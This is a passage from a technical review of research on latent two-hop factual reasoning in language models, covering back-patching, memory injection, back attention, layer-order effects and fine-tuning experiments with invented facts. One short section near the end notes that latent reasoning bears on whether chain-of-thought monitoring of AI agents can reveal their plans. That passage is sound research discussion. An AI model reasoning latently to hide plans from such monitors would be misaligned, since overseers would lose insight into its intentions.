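*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) includes a control for added computation. In models that process images and text, back-patching the image positions raised accuracy. The researchers also back-patched equivalent text prompts, which received the same extra computation but did not have the fault the procedure was meant to repair. In most settings, back-patching raised accuracy more on the image prompts than on the text prompts for a majority of layer pairs. A comparable test on two-hop questions would separate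 the benefit of moving the bridge entity from the benefit of running more layers.

### What a fixed pair of layers gains

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to make back-patching usable without knowing the answer. They always copied states from layer 15 of LLaMA 2 7B into layer 8, and trained a classifier to decide which positions to patch. On 1,024 two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 18.45 to 23.63 percent, compared with 27.44 percent for chain of thought.

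The gain of about 5 percentage points means that, on net, roughly 6 percent of the wrong answers were corrected. Biran and colleagues found a far higher 41 to 42 percent for the same model, although the new questions included some for which the model lacked a fact. The classifier also chose almost every position except the start of the text and some punctuation, so most of the gain probably came from the fixed patch itself.

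Li and colleagues got worse results with a closely related method, a version of Patchscopes that reroutes the last token's state. They used one pair of layers for all questions, rerouting it from layer 12 to layer 4 in LLaMA 2 7B. On average, the probability of the correct answer more than doubled. But the share of prompts where the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer fell from 59.5 to 53.0 percent, because the patch also raised the probability of the wrong answers.

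### Other repairs and what they require

Instead of searching for a useful hidden state, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, supplied the bridge entity themselves. For the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", they inserted "The Great Barrier Reef" into GPT-2. They marked the tokens of this name in a vector b, with a 1 for each token in the name and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. They then changed the attention output a in one layer to

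a + τ · b · Wᵀ

where W is the matrix the model uses to convert its final state into word scores, and τ sets the strength. Multiplying by its transpose turns the marked words into a vector of the same size as a hidden state.

At the best layer and strength, the probability of the correct next word rose by an average of 45 percent in GPT-2 Small and 68 percent in GPT-2 Large on 106 handwritten prompts. On 1,000 prompts generated from templates, it rose by an average of 424 percent in GPT-2 Small and 204 percent in GPT-2 Large. These increases are relative. GPT-2 Small's average starting probability on the template prompts was only 0.086 percent, so a 424 percent rise brings it to about 0.45 percent, and the model would still rarely write the correct word.

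As a control, Sakarvadia and colleagues inserted common words unrelated to each prompt at the same layer and strength. These usually lowered the probability of the correct answer. On the template prompts, they raised it by 4 to 18 percent in GPT-2 Large, compared with 204 percent for the bridge entity. The benefit therefore depends on what the researchers insert. But "The Great Barrier Reef" might make "Australia" more likely by association, whatever relation the prompt asks about.

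To supply the missing information, Li and colleagues ran the model on the second-hop question, which names the bridge entity, and copied individual component outputs from this successful run into the failing two-hop run. In LLaMA 2 7B, replacing the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the correct answer most.

To make the repair permanent, they edited the matrix W that produces the attention output in these layers. Let k* be its input in the failing run and v* its output in the successful run. They chose a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies

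Ŵᵀk* = v*, while minimising ‖ŴᵀK − V‖²

where K and V are inputs and outputs from ordinary text that the edit should leave alone. After the edit, the failing question produces the attention output that the second-hop question produced before.

In LLaMA 2 7B, accuracy rose from 6.3 to 18.3 percent on paraphrases of the edited questions and from 29.9 to 38.3 percent on other two-hop questions with the same first hop. The second gain is more informative because v* may already contain the answer to the edited question, and inserting that answer would fix the paraphrases without repairing the reasoning. In one example, an edit for a question about the nationality of C. Auguste Dupin's creator also changed the model's answer about the city where the creator died from Paris to Baltimore, which is correct for Edgar Allan Poe. This suggests that the edit made Poe himself available to the model, though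 information about the United States could also have made an American city more likely.

Back attention, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, lets a lower layer attend to states from higher layers. The model first processes the prompt normally. An added attention component then uses a lower layer's states to select information from higher layers, at any position, and adds it to the lower layer's input before the model runs again:

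B = softmax(h_low Q (h_high K)ᵀ / √d) h_high V O

Here h_low and h_high are the hidden states in the lower and higher layers; Q, K, V and O are new trainable matrices; and d is the size of the vectors being compared. Unlike back-patching, this method can move information between positions and learns which layers to use. In the Mozart example, the last token at layer 6 drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", as expected under the late-arrival account.

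On two-hop questions from the dataset by Biran and colleagues, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 percent in Mistral 7B. These figures compare models trained on the task with the original models, so some of the gain may come from learning the form of the questions or the likely answers. A fairer comparison would add an ordinary component with the same number of parameters to the original models and give them the same training.

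The repairs differ most in what someone must have before using them:

| Repair | Required beforehand | Models tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Name of the bridge entity | GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large | Probability of the correct word up 45% to 424% |
| Editing attention | Second-hop question naming the bridge entity | LLaMA 2 7B, OpenAlpaca 3B | Accuracy on paraphrases up from 6.3% to 18.3% in LLaMA 2 7B |
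| Back-patching with any pair of layers | Correct answer, to select the pair | Six LLaMA and Pythia models | 32% to 66% of wrong cases recoverable |
| Back-patching with one pair and a classifier | Questions with answers, to train the classifier | LLaMA 2 7B | Accuracy up from 18.45% to 23.63% |
| Back attention | Questions with answers, to train the new matrices | Three Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B | Accuracy up from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8% |

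The methods were tested on different questions with different measures, so we can't rank them by these results. Back attention improves accuracy the most, but it also has the most opportunity to learn the task during training. Memory injection and attention editing test more directly whether the bridge entity is missing, but they require someone to do the first hop for the model.

### Testing for a deadline

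If late resolution causes failures, supplying the bridge entity should help only up to a certain layer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports such a limit. The second hop begins to use the bridge entity in the middle layers, and inserting an entity later than that did not affect the answer. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, blocking attention to the bridge entity only from layer 24 onwards left the answers intact, so the model had finished using it by then.

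The same work also shows that a bridge entity can be present on time but in a form that leads to the wrong answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, the model could state the new fact, but its hidden state at layer 24 was closer to the new bridge entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions. The second hop then used the old entity.

Models that process images offer another test, because they must identify what a picture shows before they can recall facts about it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured entity from hidden states. In LLaVA-style models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, the classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers. The researchers argue that this is too late to use the early MLP layers that hold facts about the entity, which makes factual recall worse. In Gemma 3 12B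 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the classifiers worked well from the first layers, so using images does not always delay identification.

Other attempts to fix late resolution have had less success. Balesni and colleagues used fine-tuning to force the first fact into earlier layers than the second, but this did not produce latent two-hop reasoning. Looped models give the second hop another pass through every layer, but a looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) was still far from perfect on new two-hop questions.

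## Answers reached directly or in parallel

The late-resolution hypothesis assumes that a model reaches the target entity through the bridge entity. A model might instead go directly from source to target, or carry several possible bridge entities forward at once. The target might appear in its hidden states before the bridge does.

### Tasks with and without a visible bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for the bridge entity inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, mainly on examples where the model got both single steps and the combined answer right. In one task, the model receives a film title and must give the year the director was born. For "Cape Fear", the source entity is the film, the bridge entity is Martin Scorsese and the target entity is 1942. In another, the model receives a word and must give the Spanish translation of its antonym, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and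 then to "auténtico".

The researchers applied the logit lens to the positions of the query at each layer and ranked the vocabulary by score. They measured the reciprocal rank of an entity's first token, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. In the Spanish task, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. In the film task, they found no sign of the director before the birth year appeared.

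In 82 percent of individual examples, the intermediate answer either reached the top two (a peak reciprocal rank of at least 0.5) or never reached the top ten (a peak below 0.1). The pattern could differ even between tasks of the same form, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the sum, and adding 100 and doubling. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and the intermediate answer was often visible when the combined answer was wrong.

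The model may have used the bridge entity even when the signal is missing. The logit lens may work better for ordinary words like "authentic" than for directors' names, although a version of Patchscopes gave broadly similar results. Some of the film answers could also be guesses, which will sometimes be right because most directors of well-known films were born within a few decades of each other. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe no check like the ablated prompts used for SOCRATES.

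The researchers tested whether the visible intermediate answers affect the output. From a run that asked for German, they copied a hidden state in which one word's antonym was clearly visible into a run that asked for the Spanish antonym of a different word. The original answer became much weaker and the Spanish for the new antonym became stronger, as expected if the model translates whatever antonym it receives into Spanish. But the rise was only about a fifth as large as the fall, and the German for the new antonym rose slightly more than the Spanish. The copied state therefore also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The researchers could not run this test on the film task because the method needs a second task that starts with a film's director.

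### A fixed shift from source to target

To explain why tasks differ, Khandelwal and Pavlick compared the vectors at the two ends of the model. Every token has an input vector, which the model looks up before the first layer, and an output vector, which it uses to score that token after the last layer. For each task, they looked for a single vector t that leads from one to the other:

u(target) ≈ e(source) + t

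Here e(source) is the average input vector of the source entity's tokens, and u(target) is the output vector of the target's first token. They fitted t on 100 examples, then used the remaining examples to measure how closely the predicted vectors matched the real ones in direction. The better this fixed shift fitted a task, the weaker the signal for the bridge entity tended to be (r² = 0.65). The relationship held in four other models. A more flexible linear map predicted the signal less well than the shift did, with an average r² of 0.53.

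Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model learns during training to represent some combined relations directly, such as "birth year of the film's director", and works through the two steps for the others.

The shift itself cannot be how the model finds Scorsese's birth year. "Cape" and "Fear" have the same input vectors in every text, so their average contains almost no information about the film. The fit may be good because the answers are alike. If the output vectors for years point in similar directions, one value of t can land near all of them without picking out 1942. Llama 3 also splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is only "194".

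The main correlation may reflect differences between kinds of answer more than differences in how the model composes facts. The bridge signal was also strongly related to how well a shift fitted the second hop (r² = 0.51), which ends at the same target as the full task, but it had almost no relation to the fit for the first hop (r² = 0.02). The main correlation also rests on only 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation.

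### Whether a direct route counts as reasoning

A direct route could be a memorised pair, such as a stored link between *Cape Fear* and 1942. This link, an association shortcut, is useless for any other film, and there is no good reason to call it reasoning.

A direct answer could also come from a general mapping. A model that has to add 100 to a number and double the sum can instead double the number and add 200, because 2(x + 100) = 2x + 200. It never represents x + 100, yet it gets the right answer for numbers it has never seen in this task. The model is still reasoning in any ordinary sense, although it has replaced two steps with a shorter procedure.

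General mappings are less useful for facts, because no rule leads from a film's title to the exact year its director was born. A model could estimate the decade from the film's age, but to get the year right it needs either a stored link between the title and the year or some information about the director. If it has that information in a form the logit lens misses, the route isn't really direct.

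Changing what a model knows shows whether it answers directly by combining facts or by recalling stored pairs. Suppose a model learns who directed a new film and already knows that director's birth year. It can give the year at once only if it combines facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect step-by-step processing to extend better to new cases, but they did not test this, so it is unclear which kind of direct route their models use. It may also be wrong to assign each answer to a single route, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the Dallas question contained both a path through Texas and one that bypassed it.

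### Targets that appear before bridges

In the sequential pathway, the bridge entity becomes decodable before the target. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that this order can reverse, especially on longer questions. Extended to four hops, the Imagine question would be "What is the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born?" The bridge entities are John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan, and the target is Tokyo. An inversion occurs if Tokyo becomes decodable at the last token of the question in an earlier layer than the one where John Lennon becomes decodable at the end of "Imagine".

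The researchers tested GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset with annotated intermediate facts. They used Patchscopes on questions where the model got each individual fact and the full answer right. GPT-J had 233 such questions with two hops, 133 with three and 42 with four, and Llama 3 had 609, 330 and 275.

Patchscopes can produce almost random text from early layers, and that text may name the right entity by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90 percent of outputs least similar to the question, either across the whole dataset (the global filter) or separately for each question (the local filter). The table gives the average first layer at which each entity became decodable:

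| Model | Hops | First bridge at source, unfiltered | Target at last token, unfiltered | First bridge at source, local filter | Target at last token, local filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

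Llama 3 on four-hop questions was the only case in which the target appeared before the first bridge on average. It appeared 1.4 layers earlier without a filter, 0.8 with the local filter and 0.2 with the global filter. In GPT-J, the target of a four-hop question appeared 4 to 7 layers after the first bridge.

The evidence for inversion is stronger if later bridges are also counted. In Llama 3's unfiltered three-hop results, the target appeared at layer 4.6 and the second bridge at layer 7.4. But with the local filter applied, the second bridge appeared first, at layer 6.7, and the target at layer 7.4.

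The trend is clearer in a count of individual questions in Llama 3. Among those where both entities were decodable, the target came strictly before the first bridge in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions. The paper's statement that this inversion does not occur on two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

### Noise, guesses and early answers

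Noise that affected both entities equally would put the target first no more than half the time, so it cannot explain the 70 percent on four-hop questions. The figure could arise if the target is easier to guess than the bridge. Someone who reads only "What is the capital of the country" might guess Tokyo but would have no reason to guess John Lennon. If longer questions end more often in a capital, a country or a continent, lucky guesses would become more common with each added hop.

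The scoring also favours early hits, because it records the first layer where an entity appears. Suppose the reading run produces the right capital by chance 5 percent of the time. If the researchers try three runs at each of the first five layers and count a single mention as a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent.

The filtered results suggest that some matches occurred by chance. In Llama 3's three-hop questions, the target seemed decodable at the source entity by layer 2.6 on average, before any bridge entity. With the local filter, that average rose to layer 6.8. The four-hop result at the last token changed much less, so random text probably doesn't explain all of it.

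The filters work less well against guesses, because a sentence about Tokyo resembles a question about a capital whether or not the hidden state contained Tokyo. The reading run may also supply the answer itself. Li and colleagues tested for this weakness on hidden states from the first 15 layers, where most of the early targets appear. Removing "Imagine" from the question would be a useful control, but *Layer-Order Inversion* does not report it. If Patchscopes still recovered Tokyo in layer 4 without that word, the early signal would reflect the type of answer.

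### What the interventions add

The researchers next tested whether early states at the end of the question affect the answer. They ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to the source entity's input vectors. They copied single states from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

In GPT-J, copying early states at the last few tokens lowered that probability more than copying states at the source entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, copying states at the last few tokens had much less effect than copying them at the source entity. Information about the source entity therefore reaches the end of the question early in GPT-J and affects its answer.

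This does not show that the information is the target entity. The noise damages everything that depends on the source, so the damaged state might have held John Lennon, the word "Imagine" or just the fact that the question is about a song. Swapping in a state from a question with a different target would be more informative, as replacing Texas with California was.

The two lines of evidence also come from different models. Llama 3 shows inversion on four-hop questions, but its early states at the end of the question have little effect on the answer. Those states affect the answer more in GPT-J, where the target appears after the first bridge on average. There is no strong evidence from either model that a target present in the early layers determines the answer.

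### Recall and extraction

*Layer-Order Inversion* explains its results with a recall-and-extract account. MLPs in the early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, and attention in the later layers extracts what the answer needs. Recall builds up over successive layers at the source entity. It also builds up over successive tokens as the question gives more context, so by the last token the model may have recalled a likely answer without finding every bridge. The researchers compare this early recall at the last token to intuition because it can influence the final choice without being part of the step-by-step route.

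For a two-hop question, their account divides the probability of the target like this:

P(target) ≈ P(sequential) · P(bridge | source) · P(target | bridge) + P(direct) · P(target | direct) + other routes

P(sequential) and P(direct) are the weights of the two main routes, and the hop probabilities also depend on the relations in the question. If the sequential route has a weight of 0.6 and each hop succeeds 90 percent of the time, that route contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49. With four hops at the same success rate, it contributes about 0.39. Direct recall would then account for a larger share of correct answers on longer questions, even if its own accuracy stayed the same.

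The equation can describe almost any model, because the weights can take any value. With most of the weight on the sequential route, it reproduces the pathway that Biran and colleagues propose. It also allows for shortcuts and for the benefit of chain of thought. Testing it would require measuring the weights independently and using them to predict new results. The account does predict that weaker models rely more on direct recall, and the comparison of GPT-J with Llama 3 is consistent with this, but it covers only two models.

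The researchers also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately, and they describe two faults. In the early layers, entities from the later hops were decodable less often than in correct cases, especially at the last token. In the late layers, the target often did not stand out from the bridge entities. Hidden states in the multi-hop questions also resembled those in the matching single-fact questions less closely when the model failed, and the difference between correct and incorrect cases grew with later hops.

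The second fault resembles the competition that Yu and colleagues found, where the bridge entity outscores the target. The first is harder to interpret because both accounts predict weak recall of later entities. A model that works strictly in sequence would also have trouble recalling Tokyo if it had failed to find Yoko Ono.

### Several bridge entities at once

A model could also use bridge entities without choosing a single one. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that middle layers activate a range of possible bridge entities and that later layers apply the second relation to all of them in parallel.

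Suppose a model is unsure where someone was born and assigns a probability of 40 percent to Mexico, 30 percent to Spain and 30 percent to France. It is asked for the first digit of the birth country's calling code. If the model settles on Mexico (52), it answers 5. If it carries all three countries forward, it gives 3 a probability of 60 percent, because the codes for Spain (34) and France (33) both start with 3.

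Shalev and colleagues tested the idea on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces from the dataset by Press and colleagues, using two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the scores of 117 countries. They then fitted a matrix Q for each type of question:

target scores ≈ Q × country scores

The target scores come from the last layer. The matrix Q depends on the second relation but not on the person, so the same Q has to work for every celebrity. From about two thirds of the way through the models, country scores predicted more than half of the variation in target scores on average. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they predicted 86 percent. On average, country scores from the middle layers also predicted the last-layer target scores better than target scores from those layers did.

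The researchers then asked the same questions about 100 invented people. The matrices fitted on real celebrities still explained over 30 percent of the variation on average, and 61 percent for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. Training text contains no link between an invented person and a calling code, so memorised pairs cannot explain this result. The models seem to pick out some likely countries and produce answers that match them.

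The evidence is correlational, as Shalev and colleagues acknowledge. An invented name that sounds Spanish could make both "Spain" and "Madrid" more likely without the model using one to reach the other. Shalev and colleagues argue that this explanation is less plausible when a whole ranking of countries matches the ranking of their answers, but a name can also suggest several countries and their capitals. The method also doesn't cover years, which lack clear single tokens, so it can't be used on the hardest questions in SOCRATES.

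### Where the bridge entity does affect the answer

Interventions on questions about places give better evidence that the bridge matters. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found a small group of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that help Gemma-2-27B identify a country. Copying these heads' output from one prompt into another about a different country moved the first prompt's answer into the top ten at least 73 percent of the time, and into first place more than 40 percent of the time. Before the copying, that answer usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

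Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, checked how often the much smaller Gemma-2-2B represents a bridge entity when answering 100 questions about capitals. The bridge was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. An automatic method found features for the bridge in 97 of the attribution graphs, and a manual check found them in two more. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their strength raised it.

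Doubling them also helped on questions the model had answered wrongly. For those questions, the bridge entity was present and pushed the model towards the right capital, but too weakly to produce the right answer.

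## Combining facts taught by fine-tuning

Most of the evidence so far concerns facts that models learned in pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text. Searches of that text can miss a document that links source and target. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to existing models through fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples.

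In the main example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Russ is the source entity, Hay the bridge and Showing the target. No earlier text connects this Russ with Showing, so a model cannot have memorised the answer in pretraining. It can't guess the answer from the relation either, because Showing is no likelier a birthplace than the other invented cities. If a model reliably and immediately names the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it must have combined the two facts, unless the fine-tuning examples themselves link Russ to Showing.

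Failure to combine invented facts is harder to interpret, because the model could still combine real ones. An invented fact appears in a few dozen similar training sentences, whereas a real one may have appeared in thousands of varied documents.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets like Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training examples included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once immediately, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, always in separate documents, and the researchers tested them on the two-hop questions. With 30 wordings of each item, the training set had 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

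Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts through fine-tuning. They did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out a chain of thought, but performed at chance without one.

Accuracy could miss some progress, since a model might move Showing from its hundredth most likely answer to its second and still score zero. For the two open models, the researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They compared it with the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions. Even a weak tendency to connect Russ with Showing would make the loss lower on the correct answers than on the shuffled ones. The two losses stayed almost identical throughout training.

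The 450 demonstrations of immediate answers evidently did not teach a method that worked on new triplets. A model can learn those answers by memorising which city goes with which person, and nothing in the training penalises this. Removing the demonstrations from Llama 3 8B's training set did not make its immediate answers worse, because they were already at chance.

### Testing the order of storage

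The models may have failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order, with Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage. But if fine-tuning put each fact in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone would leave accuracy at about 50 percent.

Balesni and colleagues treat 50 percent as a lower bound because a model may store a fact more than once. Suppose it stores two copies of each fact, all in random layers. The lookup fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so accuracy should be about 83 percent. The measured accuracy was far below both figures.

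This argument assumes that facts are spread evenly over the layers. If fine-tuning packs nearly all of them into the same few layers, the right order could be much rarer. The researchers therefore controlled the order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. They taught the first-hop facts while training only layers 0 to 12.
2. They taught the second-hop facts while training only layers 12 to 24.
3. They trained all layers on the two-hop questions.

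The researchers ran the sequence twice to limit forgetting and compared the result with a model that went through the same stages with every layer trainable. Placing the facts in order slightly lowered the loss on immediate answers, but it remained close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with a chain of thought, so it had fewer facts to combine. Even so, the right order was not enough to produce two-hop answers.

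### Training the bridge representation

Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so a memorised answer counts as much as a reasoned one. In another attempt, Balesni and colleagues also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity:

total loss = language-model loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss used the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. One version of the loss fell when the logit lens gave the bridge entity a higher probability, and the other fell when the hidden state's direction was closer to that of the bridge entity's input vector. The constant c sets the weight of this extra term.

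Neither version improved immediate answers on the held-out questions. The models learned to represent the bridge entity as required on the training questions, but the bridge loss stayed near chance on the held-out ones. The models had apparently memorised which bridge entity to represent for each training question. The failure is less informative as a result, because the held-out questions never tested what would happen if the bridge entity were present at layer 10. As the researchers acknowledge, the extra term also did not reward the model for using the bridge entity to look up a second fact.

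### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. For example, a single training answer stated that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. After this training, the model answered some held-out two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought.

This is weak evidence that the model combined the facts. When it learns to predict "Showing" at the end of that passage, "Russ" has already appeared, so training can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned this shortcut in pretraining, but it may learn it during fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They always put the facts in logical order because of the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". That order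 makes the shortcut possible, since Russ can become a cue for Showing only if Showing comes later in the passage.

The researchers also separated the two facts with other text. Sentences about Russ's and Hay's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance. A direct link between "Russ" and the city would weaken in much this way, since "Russ" now appears before as many as eleven cities. But combining the facts could also become harder when more names come between them, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

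A further test could distinguish between the two explanations by also teaching the model, in a separate document, that Hay has a brother called Tom. No passage would link Tom to Showing, so the model could answer where Tom's sister was born only by combining two facts. Balesni and colleagues do not report such a test.

Llama 3 8B also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts for eleven triplets in random order. The model has to connect Russ to Hay and Hay to Showing, since there is no simpler cue in the prompt to the right city. But it can use attention to find both facts in the prompt, so it does not need to recall either from its parameters. This shows that the model can combine facts it has just read, which may be much easier than combining facts stored in its parameters.

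### One invented fact and one known fact

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of the same paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argued that language models lack a general ability for latent two-hop reasoning. They based this on the experiments described so far and on a comparison of nine leading models on real facts, and suggested that it might be a basic limitation like the reversal curse. They also saw a possible safety benefit, because AI agents that cannot reason latently would have to write out their plans where people could read them.

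The 2025 revision still reports failures with two invented facts but reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are capable of latent two-hop reasoning. The main reason is a new experiment that combines one invented fact with one real one. It adapts a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024).

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the fact that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model could already have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it for the creator or release year of Nadia's favourite language and required an immediate answer. They repeated this with 17 datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real entities of one type, and asked 63 types of two-hop question in total.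 The fine-tuning data contained only the first-hop facts.

The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64 percent (0.99 × 0.65) correctly. It therefore seems to have succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions whose facts it knew, a compositionality gap of about 69 percent.

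This estimate is rough because it divides one average by another. Suppose the questions were of two equally common types. On the first type, the model knows every second fact and gets 40 percent of the two-hop questions right. On the second, it knows 30 percent of the second facts and gets no two-hop questions right. The averages are again 65 and 20 percent, but the model combines the facts it knows 40 percent of the time on the first type and never on the second. Accuracy did vary substantially with the type of bridge and target entity. A proper calculation of the gap would check both facts for each question.

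Some of the 20 percent must also come from chance. The researchers restricted immediate answers to valid options, so random guessing among 20 equally common answers would score 5 percent, and questions with fewer possible answers would be easier to guess. Names may also help. In one of the paper's examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might favour Finland's capital because of the name alone. Surnames would not help with questions about a person's favourite programming language.

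Even with these reservations, success in the mixed experiment is much better evidence of composition than success with a shared document. No training passage mentions both Nadia and Odersky, so the model can connect them only through Scala. However, if the restricted answer options for a question about the creator were all creators, the model could succeed by favouring whichever one it associates with Scala, without using the relation in the question. It would still depend on the bridge entity, but it would not be making a full second hop.

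Because its conclusion changed, the revised paper no longer treats failure on two-hop questions as a sign that written reasoning will reveal what agents plan. It recommends giving agents whole tasks while another model monitors their chain of thought, and measuring what the monitor misses.

### The bridge entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues propose that models often fail without a chain of thought because the bridge entity has two roles and its representation may suit only one of them. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training shapes a late hidden state so that it gives the word "Hay" a high score. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input, and the model learns to look up the city from the hidden states that this input produces. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to start the second lookup from the output form of "Hay",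 which may be quite different from the input form. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then processes it as an input.

Under this hypothesis, unlike late resolution, the second hop could fail even if the model identified Hay in an early layer. That would explain why putting the facts in the right order didn't help.

It does not by itself explain why the mixed case works, and Balesni and colleagues leave that contrast open. In their preliminary experiments, differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not account for it. One possibility is that familiar entities are easier to use as bridges. Scala has appeared in many documents both as an answer and as a subject, so the model may have learned a representation that works in both roles. Each invented spouse appears in just two facts, so training may do little to connect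 them. But the two experiments also differ in their relations and in how many facts are new, so they can't show that familiarity explains the contrast. A cleaner test would use Scala as the bridge but invent both facts about it.

Related evidence comes from *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which studies how much information a model of a given size can store. Its results suggest that transformers have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but only once if they use a chain of thought. This would make sense if the model needs one copy of a fact for the first hop and another for the second. A model that learns a fact only well enough to repeat it may not store the extra copy. Direct tests of the mismatch between input and output forms used small models trained from scratch.

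### What a new fact needs to be usable

Feng and colleagues give a more detailed account of how a newly taught fact can support further conclusions. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and can then say that people in his city speak Japanese. Fine-tuning stored only the link between John Doe and Tokyo, so other parts of the model must already have been able to retrieve that link and use it. Feng and colleagues call this machinery an extractive structure and divide the components involved into three kinds:

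- Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights, the model's parameters.
- Upstream components process the question into a form that retrieves the stored fact.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved information into the answer.

In the Tokyo example, the new fact is the first hop, and downstream components supply the step from Tokyo to Japanese. The researchers also taught facts that serve as the second hop, such as that the mayor of London is John Doe. Before the model can name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge, upstream components have to recall London.

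They tested the account on OLMo 7B with 20 invented names and 20 real cities. During fine-tuning, they kept some layers frozen at their original values, so that the model had to store the new facts elsewhere. The table gives the average rank of the correct two-hop answer, where 0 is first place and random order among 20 candidates would give 9.5:

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
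|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Whenever fine-tuning could change at least some layers, the model recalled the new facts perfectly. But it could make little use of a fact as the first hop if the fact was stored only in the last 8 layers, or as the second hop if it was stored only in the first 24. Testing recall therefore does not show which inferences the model can use a fact in.

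These results also cast doubt on the storage-order experiment. Balesni and colleagues put the second-hop facts in layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. If that model resembles OLMo 7B, the facts were stored in the right order but still too early for the second hop to use them. This can't explain the original failure, though, because the models in that experiment could store facts in any layer.

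*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) reports two ways of retrieving facts learned by fine-tuning. A model can add the information while it processes the entity's name, or recall it at the last token before it answers. Either route is enough in some cases, but others require both.

### How models learn to use new facts

Feng and colleagues propose that models build extractive structures when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. Suppose a model has learned where someone lives and is then trained on a statement of which language people in that person's city speak. It could memorise the new statement or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to derive it from and has to memorise it.

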